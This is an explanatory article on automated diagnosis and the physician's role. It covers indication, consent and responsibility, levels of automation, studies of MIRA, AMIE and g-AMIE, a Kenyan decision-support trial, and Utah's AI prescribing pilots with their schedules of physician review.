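# Automated diagnosis and the physician's role in medical indication, informed consent and responsibility

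## The steps of a medical decision and the physician's part in each

Automated diagnosis is the use of software to infer what is wrong with a patient from symptoms, images or test results. Most such software now uses machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that finds patterns in large numbers of past cases and uses them to estimate what is likely in a new one. Much of it advises a clinician, who then decides, but some also issues prescriptions. HealthDay reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) that an app from Nolla Health began assessing acne and issuing prescriptions for it in the US state of Utah on 5 October 2026. Physicians are to check fewer of the prescriptions as the trial proceeds.

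How much automated diagnosis changes the physician's role depends on which part of a medical decision the software takes over. Physicians have long handled most of the parts themselves, often within one visit, so there was little need to tell them apart until software began to do some of them.

### One case, step by step

In a typical hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman tells her family physician that her heart sometimes races. The physician asks how often and for how long, asks what medicines she takes, feels an irregular pulse, and orders a blood test and an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Her answers, the irregular pulse and the test results are the findings. The physician contributes largely by choosing what to ask and what to measure, which is easy to overlook.

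The tracing shows atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating. Clots can form there, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. When diagnosing, the physician gives the findings a name and looks for other conditions that might be causing them, such as an overactive thyroid.

A diagnosis does not settle what to do. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower the woman's risk of stroke but raise her risk of serious bleeding. Someone has to judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk for her, given her age, her kidneys and her other medicines. This step establishes the medical indication, which is the reasoned professional judgement that a measure is justified for this patient's condition, given its expected benefit and risk.

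The physician then explains the proposal to the patient in plain language, checks that she has understood it, and asks for her consent. Informed consent is her voluntary agreement, given after she has learned and understood what matters to the choice. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* (2024) states that she must be able to take in the information, weigh the consequences, understand the benefits, risks and alternatives, and communicate a decision. Treatment without valid consent is unethical, and in many places illegal, even if it does no harm.

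The woman agrees, and the physician prescribes the drug, sets the dose and arranges follow-up. If things go badly, she and her family will usually ask the same physician to explain why. In a modern health service, a laboratory, a cardiologist and a pharmacist would each have done some of this work, but a licensed professional would have been involved each time one step led to the next.

### Two separate justifications

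Two of these steps, indication and consent, are conditions for giving the drug. If the drug is indicated but the woman refuses it, the physician may not give it. The physician also should not give it if her heart rhythm is normal, even if she wants it because a friend had a stroke.

German law and medical ethics call this arrangement the two-pillar model. *Indikation als unverzichtbare Grundlage ärztlichen Handelns* (Dutzmann, Duttge and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from an association of intensive-care and emergency physicians, states that every diagnostic or therapeutic measure requires both an indication and the informed consent of the patient or a representative. Patients have a right to refuse an indicated measure but no right to demand one that is not indicated. The indication remains after a refusal, so the woman who declines the drug today can accept it next month.

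*Medizinische Indikationsstellung und Ökonomisierung* (2015), by the Bundesärztekammer, Germany's national medical association, describes the indication as a first filter. It comes before consent and does not depend on it. It determines what the physician may offer and shapes what the physician must explain. But the indication never suffices on its own, since outside emergencies only the patient's agreement can justify the intervention.

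Cosmetic operations and caesarean sections on request are exceptions to this model because they go ahead without an indication. The Bundesärztekammer accepts such measures if a competent, well-informed patient expressly wants them and no physician is forced to take part. Some German jurists would go further and let informed consent replace the indication in general. Dutzmann and colleagues reply that this would turn medicine into a service trade for which nobody would need a medical licence. That reply is partly a defence of the profession's standing. The better reason for requiring both indication and consent is that the patient usually knows far less than the person offering the treatment, and so cannot rely on her own agreement to screen out a bad offer.

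Both documents assign the first pillar, the indication, to a physician. The Bundesärztekammer states that an indication should not be understood as an algorithm, because it joins scientific facts to the circumstances of one person's life. It wrote this in 2015 about hospitals' financial incentives, so the statement is poor evidence of what software can do a decade later. The case for two justifications holds whether a physician or software supplies the first.

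### Five kinds of responsibility

Eight months later the woman is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. It turns out she had been taking ibuprofen, a painkiller she buys without a prescription, which makes bleeding more likely in anyone on an anticoagulant. The question of who is responsible can now mean several things.

Everyone and everything that contributed to the bleed is causally responsible for it: both drugs, the physician who prescribed one, the pharmacist who dispensed it, and the woman who took the other. Causal responsibility does not imply blame. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and it usually requires control over what happened and knowledge of what one was doing. Blaming the physician is hard to justify if the physician asked about painkillers and the woman forgot to mention the ibuprofen, but if the physician never asked, not knowing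 about the ibuprofen is a weak excuse.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that things go well from now on. The physician has to reconsider the anticoagulant, and the practice ought to add a question about painkillers to its forms, even if nobody did anything wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for the decision to those it affects, here the woman and her family. The head of the practice may owe them that explanation even without having met her. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, or exposure to a legal penalty. It often depends on whether the physician met the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a competent clinician in the same circumstances.

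When a single physician is in charge, most of these responsibilities fall on that physician. Suppose software took the history and never asked about painkillers, and the physician approved its draft after a glance. The developer then also helped cause any resulting harm, and the physician still owes an explanation but can explain less. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a study of diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argue that accountability usually rests with whoever makes the decision. In their view, a clinician who reviews and endorses the output remains accountable, but accountability becomes unclear when nobody does this. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame.

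### From decision support to autonomous systems

A decision support system advises a clinician, who reviews the advice and decides. An autonomous system makes a diagnosis or treatment decision that takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. Many arrangements fall between a simple alert and a machine that prescribes.

One influential way of dividing the range of automation comes from billing. American insurers pay for medical services by code, and *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the categories that the American Medical Association adopted for software. Assistive software detects something a physician might miss. Augmentative software analyses or measures, and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion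 itself. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024), a legal study of automated medical decisions in the European Union, adds an intermediate type, in which the system decides most cases and asks for human input on the rest.

| Arrangement | Example | What moves to the machine | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Computer-aided detection on medical images (Frank and colleagues) | Spotting a finding | Analyses, interprets and reports |
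| Augmentative | Estimate of coronary blood flow from a CT scan (Frank and colleagues) | Measuring a finding | Interprets the figure and makes the diagnosis |
| Suggested diagnosis | Classifier that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant (van Kolfschooten) | A first proposal for the diagnosis | Looks at the lesion and decides |
| Partial automation | Image reader that passes on only borderline cases (van Kolfschooten) | The diagnosis in clear cases | Makes the diagnosis in borderline cases |
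| Autonomous diagnosis | Retinal examination for diabetic eye disease (Frank and colleagues) | The diagnosis | Decides on treatment |
| Autonomous prescribing | Utah's acne app after its first phase (HealthDay) | Findings, diagnosis, indication and prescription | Checks cases afterwards |

Van Kolfschooten's example of full automation is an AI insulin system that would read a patient's sensor data, learn the patient's habits and deliver doses accordingly. A physician could judge once that such a device is indicated, and the patient could consent once. The software would then make dosing decisions day and night that neither of them sees.

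Other scales have more levels. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) reports a proposal to borrow five degrees of automation from self-driving cars, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) specifies who holds decision authority and what oversight applies at each level. The borrowed scale comes with the idea that the doctor's share of the blame shrinks and the designer's grows as automation rises. *When Doctors and AI Interact* doubts this because "autonomy" is hard to define for algorithms that so many people have helped shape. The idea also treats responsibility as a single quantity that passes from one party to another, whereas in the bleeding case the physician could remain accountable even if most of the causal contribution lay elsewhere.

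For deciding when a system has crossed the line, Brown and Yamoah give the most usable test. An autonomous diagnostic agent, in their definition, meets three conditions:

- It analyses clinical data about a specific patient, such as symptoms, images or test results, without needing a clinician's input in real time.
- It produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a triage category or a recommendation, that someone is meant to act on.
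- No mandatory human review stands between that output and the clinical action that follows.

Most decision support meets the first two conditions, so the third determines which systems count as autonomous. It also covers systems that were not intended to be autonomous, where a clinician could check the output but a crowded clinic means that no one has to. In Brown and Yamoah's clearest example, however, the autonomy is deliberate. Tuberculosis programmes in Tanzania use software to read chest X-rays in places without radiologists, and the software's classification alone may determine whether a patient is sent for further testing or sent home.

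The billing categories define autonomy differently. Frank and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomous software. At the lowest level, the device offers a diagnosis or management options, and a clinician must act to carry them out. At the middle level, the device starts a course of action and gives the clinician a chance to override it. At the highest level, the clinician must take the initiative to intervene. A device at the lowest level counts as autonomous for billing but would probably fail Brown and Yamoah's third condition, so two people can agree on what a product does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

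The Utah acne trial shows that an app can become autonomous without any change to its software. According to HealthDay, a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a monthly check covers at least 10% of them. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that to advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case in which it should have stopped and called a physician. The app becomes autonomous at patient 101 because physicians then review its prescriptions after they go out instead of before.

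It can also be unclear which step has moved. Another Utah trial lets software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents this as routine administrative work. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, objected in a letter to the office that a renewal often requires someone to judge afresh whether the drug is still appropriate. The woman with atrial fibrillation, for example, may have weaker kidneys and be taking different medicines a year later, so renewing her anticoagulant means deciding again whether it is indicated. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's rules require the software to refer a case to a physician when information conflicts or a medicine may be causing problems, and they limit the number of refills before a visit to a clinician.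 People therefore still make part of the judgement, in advance and for all patients at once.

### What "erosion" of the physician's role could mean

A physician can lose tasks, skill, authority, or the basis for being held responsible. People who worry that the physician's role is eroding often mean one of these losses but cite evidence about another.

Tasks are the easiest to count, but it is uncertain whether AI will reduce or increase them, since Frank and colleagues note that complex output from AI can increase a physician's work. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Skills and tasks may be lost at different rates. A physician who reads every heart tracing with the computer's interpretation printed at the top still has the task, but may slowly lose the ability to do it without the printout.

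Authority is the physician's freedom to judge what is medically indicated and propose it to the patient, as Funer and Wiesing (2024) describe it in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*. A hospital that required its physicians to follow the software's advice on anticoagulants would take away this authority, even if they still had all the skills they needed. Funer and Wiesing distinguish this individual freedom from the profession's collective freedom to set its own standards, which can be reduced even when the individual freedom is not. KSL reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic trial, and the state declined. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal at the time.

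Funer and Wiesing argue that physicians hold their authority only as a means to the patient's welfare, so anything that serves patients better may justly limit it. A physician may still depart from the software's recommendation, but needs reasons why it is not best for the particular patient. On this view, physicians who object to losing authority must show that patients are worse off.

The basis for holding a physician responsible is harder to see from outside. Funer and Wiesing say it includes the ability to assess the patient's situation, follow the best evidence and professional standards, and reach a decision together with the patient. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, tie it to skill. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system trained at a single New York cancer hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed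 that its advice followed American prescribing habits, although their own patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. They could correct for this because they knew the field well enough to notice it. A physician without that knowledge would have had the same authority to overrule the system but would not have known when to do so.

Utah's Office of AI Policy keeps formal responsibility in place by requiring that each prescription be issued under a physician's licence, that companies insure themselves or buy malpractice cover, and that patients keep their usual legal remedies. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times*, as HealthDay reported, that each acne prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A patient who has a bad reaction would therefore know which clinician to name to a lawyer, but in the later phases that clinician may never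 have seen the case.

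## Which diagnostic and treatment decisions machines now make

Utah's acne trial is unusual because it lets software prescribe before a physician looks at the case. Most of the evidence that AI can diagnose and treat comes from simulated patients, and a smaller part comes from clinics where a clinician still makes the decision. Simulations allow a fair comparison between software and physicians on identical cases, but only studies of real patients can show whether better answers lead to better health.

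### Simulated patients

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can choose and carry out actions as well as write text. It works through a whole emergency visit inside a sealed, simulated hospital record system. Researchers in Dresden, Heidelberg and elsewhere built MIRA on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and published their test in *Nature* in June 2026. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools.

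Each case comes from the record of a real emergency patient in a public American database called MIMIC-IV. Kather's *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes how the simulation recreates the visit from this record. A second AI agent plays the patient and answers MIRA's questions from the documented history. MIRA can then request an examination, a blood test or a scan, and the system returns the real patient's result. It returns only the earliest result of each kind, so that MIRA sees the patient's condition on arrival, before treatment. If the real patient never had the test, MIRA gets no result. In one example, MIRA takes a history, orders blood tests and a chest scan, and diagnoses pneumonia. It then admits the patient, continues their usual medicines and prescribes two antibiotics with doses and instructions.

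The full test had 574 cases covering eight diagnoses, from appendicitis (148 cases) to pancreatic cancer (23). According to The Decoder, MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases. It did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%). Physicians also diagnosed 311 of the cases, using the same tools under the same conditions. On these, MIRA matched the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, four experienced specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and residents in 71.1%.

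MIRA also made treatment decisions. Specialists who did not know whether a plan came from MIRA or a physician found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans and no wrong doses for patients with poor kidney function. MIRA did not miss any patient who needed admission, but its makers acknowledge that a small share of its recommendations departed from best practice.

MIRA's lead of almost ten percentage points over specialists may come partly from the extra information it gathered. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), noted that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the physicians did. In a real hospital, the extra tests would cost money and take time. Xing also noted that the lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis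 and pancreatitis.

Every patient in the simulation had one of eight diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about the many emergency patients who turn out to have something else, or nothing serious. Whether a test result exists can also be a clue, because it shows that the real physicians thought the test worth doing. The human participants had the same clue, so it may have raised everyone's scores without necessarily favouring MIRA. MIRA may also have had an advantage over the human participants, because its underlying models could have been trained on the public MIMIC-IV data.

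*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a second *Nature* paper published at the same time, describes how Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) manages a patient over several visits. One part of the system chats with the patient. The other takes about 80 seconds to search clinical guidelines, write four draft plans and merge them into one, with references to the guidelines. The plan lists what to ask or measure during the visit, which tests to order and which treatments to start.

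In a trial summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled 100 multi-visit scenarios from five specialties, with actors playing the patients by text chat. AMIE matched the physicians in its overall reasoning about management, and its treatments and tests were more precise and closer to the guidelines. The Decoder reports that reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan at the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plan in 72%.

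The scenarios were written to reflect British guidelines, and reviewers scored the plans partly on how well they followed guidelines, which suits AMIE because it searches guidelines before it answers. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that following guidelines so closely may or may not help in real care, where adapting to the individual often matters as much. In a sample plan for a fictional patient with an undiagnosed adrenal tumour that raises blood pressure, AMIE ordered the right hormone tests but did not consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

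Newer models have since overtaken the ones both systems used. The Decoder reports that when Google's researchers moved AMIE's specialised setup from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the setup lost almost all its advantage over the plain model. The published scores therefore probably understate what current general-purpose models can do on such cases, though a better model does not make the simulated patients more realistic.

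### Real patients, with a clinician deciding

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. This version of AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible, whereas another version gives its conclusions only to a supervising physician. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

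A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if the patient seemed in danger, the chat caused serious distress, AMIE's advice might cause harm, or the patient asked to end it. No supervising physician had to stop a chat. Supervisors added a remark three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so its patients were at lower risk than people who might type their symptoms into a public chatbot.

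Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. This diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven candidates in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and first in 56%. The list was therefore a good reminder of what to consider, but treatment based on AMIE's first choice alone would often have been for the wrong condition.

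Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing the source of each plan. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Making a plan practical and cost-effective depends on knowing the patient's circumstances and what the clinic can offer, and AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system.

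The comparison does not show how the clinicians would have done without AMIE, because they had its transcript and list of diagnoses. In the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read this material, 57% of answers were that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE's list may also have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, so the record often held only the clinician's judgement. The study does show that patients will use such a system before a visit and that most clinicians find the result helpful. It did not test what happens when someone acts on AMIE's treatment plans, because neither patients nor clinicians received them.

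A much larger trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients afterwards. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network, in and around Nairobi. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the notes as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer can ignore the advice, so this is decision support.

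The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. In the 2,000 visits that a panel of family physicians reviewed, the officers with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

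The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral to a hospital, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio favoured AI at 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

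Better diagnoses may not lead to better outcomes, for several reasons. The panel judged diagnoses from the written record, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. A better diagnosis also has to change the treatment to improve the outcome. Officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients at similar rates, and Agweyu and colleagues describe this prescribing habit as deeply ingrained. Finally, about 98 in 100 patients had no treatment failure even without AI, so there were few failures to prevent.

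Officers also often did not use the advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal, and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92% of them. The officers followed that advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. If the panel was right, much of the potential benefit was lost because officers did not fully follow the advice. The trial did not test giving the software more authority, though some would argue for that from these results.

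The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The language model costs about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

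### Eye screening and insulin doses

Software has diagnosed diabetic eye disease without a physician for years. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment can prevent much of the loss. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, and those who test negative are tested again in a year. In the trial that supported the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

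This decision is easier to hand over to a machine than most. The question is narrow, the photographs are standardised, and a false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will correct it. A missed case is worse because the patient may not be examined again for a year. Safety therefore depends mainly on the accuracy of the negative results, which no physician reviews.

UpDoc, an FDA-cleared insulin-dosing system, changes treatment as well. The clinician still decides whether the patient needs insulin and how far the dose may safely move, and the software makes frequent small corrections within those limits. FDA clearance means that the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not by itself show that patients have fewer complications.

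### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial with Doctronic covers more drugs and more kinds of patients than either of these systems. Patients go to a website, confirm that they are in the state, and answer questions about their health and medicines. The software checks their prescription history and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers them to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The trial excludes controlled substances and injections. The company has charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

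The trial needs special permission because state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). A 2024 Utah law lets the state suspend its own rules for such experiments. Utah cannot suspend federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the state's medical licensing board, describes three phases with progressively less physician review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the software has issued them, and in the third, only random samples. Fierce Healthcare, however, describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would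 be a much weaker safeguard. The state has since approved a similar trial by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines, for which the Utah Department of Commerce has published stricter thresholds.

| Trial | Physician approves first | Physician reviews soon afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | All renewals in phase one; the first 250 in each drug class (Becker's Hospital Review) | Phase two | Random samples | Consistent safety, with no percentage in the state's letter |
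| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly | At least 95% |

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, the first physician therefore held back six or seven recommended renewals, and about two remained unapproved after the second review. The software referred the other 28 requests to a physician, who considered nearly a third of those referrals overly cautious.

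These figures are encouraging but weak. The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, the sample was small, and the second review could only raise the approval rate because it covered only cases that the first physician had not approved. The first physician's approval rate of 91% would fall well short of the threshold for Legion, although the two trials may not count agreement in the same way. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. This would spare patients some needless referrals, but the system could also approve more unsuitable renewals.

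A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. If nobody had asked the woman taking an anticoagulant about painkillers, her ibuprofen use would have gone unmentioned and her renewal would have looked routine to both the software and the physicians. Access to her usual physician's records might have helped, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require it. Undated slides from the State of Utah include better record and continuity requirements among the later changes, along with outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug from the list.

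About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published scale, rated the risk from none to minor-to-moderate in cases where the software and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the safety record does not show how the software would perform without them.

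The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients its name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data, and where to complain. Patients must confirm that they have received this information before the software discusses a renewal. The clause does not require Doctronic to disclose how often physicians disagree with the software.

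The agreement leaves patients their usual legal remedies and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices involved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The state's licensing division has agreed not to enforce its main conduct rules against a prescriber who relies on the software, merely lends a name to the renewal, and never deals with the patient. That physician would be largely safe from professional discipline for the renewal but might still be sued. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello said that the courts had not yet settled the liability questions, mostly because no one had brought those questions before them.

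Physicians' organisations object to the whole arrangement. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. Like Public Citizen, the board argued that a renewal needs a fresh assessment covering side effects and interactions, and it warned that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

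The state answered the next day that the software has to make those checks, that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, and that physicians were approving every renewal anyway. The last point was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not justify the third. Doctronic's proposal to the state contains a better reply, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the software may do more checks than many patients get now, even if it does fewer than the board thinks they should get. The disagreement is largely about whether to compare the software with good practice or with usual practice, and the published results do not measure either.

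The experiment has since grown. The state and the board set up a joint working group, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four companies with trials on 9 October: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began. Its twelve-month agreement, signed in October 2025, allows one extension of up to a year, so in December 2026 the trial can be running only under that extension.

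## How clinicians supervise automated diagnosis and what their review adds

A supervising clinician (one who reviews, approves or audits the software's decisions) can make those decisions safer, but can also leave a mistake in place or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Which happens more often depends on how good the software already is and on what the clinician can see and change. Utah's plan for Doctronic assumes that a physician's approval makes each renewal safer until the software has shown that it can manage without that approval.

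### Three arrangements

In the strictest arrangement, a clinician approves every decision before it reaches the patient. The clinician sees the information the software has gathered and its proposal, and can edit the proposal, reject it or speak to the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of K Health, an online clinic whose chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient, and a physician reviews every prescription before it is issued. A chatbot at the telehealth company Alan is supervised even more closely. A general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation.

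Clinicians can save more time by handling only the cases that the software flags. They control those cases completely but never see the others, so nobody catches an error that the software makes with confidence. For example, ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, answers the questions it can and sends the rest to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

In a milder version, the software's output determines how much human review a case gets. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) presents PulmoFoundation, which reads microscope slides of lung tissue, and estimates the effect of such a rule at one hospital. If the software classified a sample as malignant with high confidence, one pathologist would sign the report without a second pathologist's review. The researchers set the confidence cut-offs so that at least 99%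 of these findings were correct. The rule would have covered 69% of biopsies and 83% of the samples that pathologists examine during surgery, and would have avoided about 1,350 second reviews a year for the surgical samples alone. However, the researchers set the cut-offs on the same patients they used to measure the savings, so the rule may do worse on new patients.

In the loosest form of supervision, clinicians audit a sample of cases afterwards. Vedadi and colleagues note that physicians already supervise some nurse practitioners this way, reviewing charts or prescriptions under a written agreement. The auditor can't change the original decision but can call the patient back and have the system corrected or stopped. Suppose an app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong. An auditor who checks a random 10% will see, on average, one of the ten. Auditing therefore protects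 later patients, by prompting corrections to the system, much more than it protects the people whose prescriptions were wrong.

### g-AMIE: the AI interviews, the physician approves

The most detailed test of case-by-case approval used g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot. Vedadi and colleagues built it for asynchronous oversight, in which the chatbot talks with the patient first and a clinician reviews and approves its conclusions later.

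g-AMIE first takes a general history by text chat. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart, and then it summarises what it has heard and invites corrections. It may not give individual medical advice, which means any diagnosis or recommendation that applies to this patient in particular. A separate AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

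After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with four parts: what the patient reported, what examinations and tests have shown, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. The supervising physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side, and can edit the note and message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

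In the test, actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, chatting once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had produced them, and another group of physicians rated the drafts before and after the reviewers edited them.

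g-AMIE produced the best drafts. It asked about 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, against 40% and 52% in the two human groups. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, against 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The supervising physicians sent its message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios.

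Supervision took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. That figure compares this experiment with an earlier one, so differences between the experiments may account for some of the reduction. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE wrote more.

The physicians' edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Across 60 scenarios, the edits made the diagnosis better in 4, worse in 13 and neither in 43. The same physicians improved 12 of the 60 drafts by early-career physicians and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They were evidently able to improve a diagnosis, but g-AMIE's drafts left less room for improvement.

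Vedadi and colleagues offer several reasons for caution about this result. Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average, since good drafts have more room to get worse. The supervising physicians had no training in the task and did not know which tests or clinics the imaginary health service could offer. They may also have had different purposes from the raters, since a physician may edit a note for the patient, the next clinician or the insurer. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could mark a note down for this even if it would make no patient worse off.

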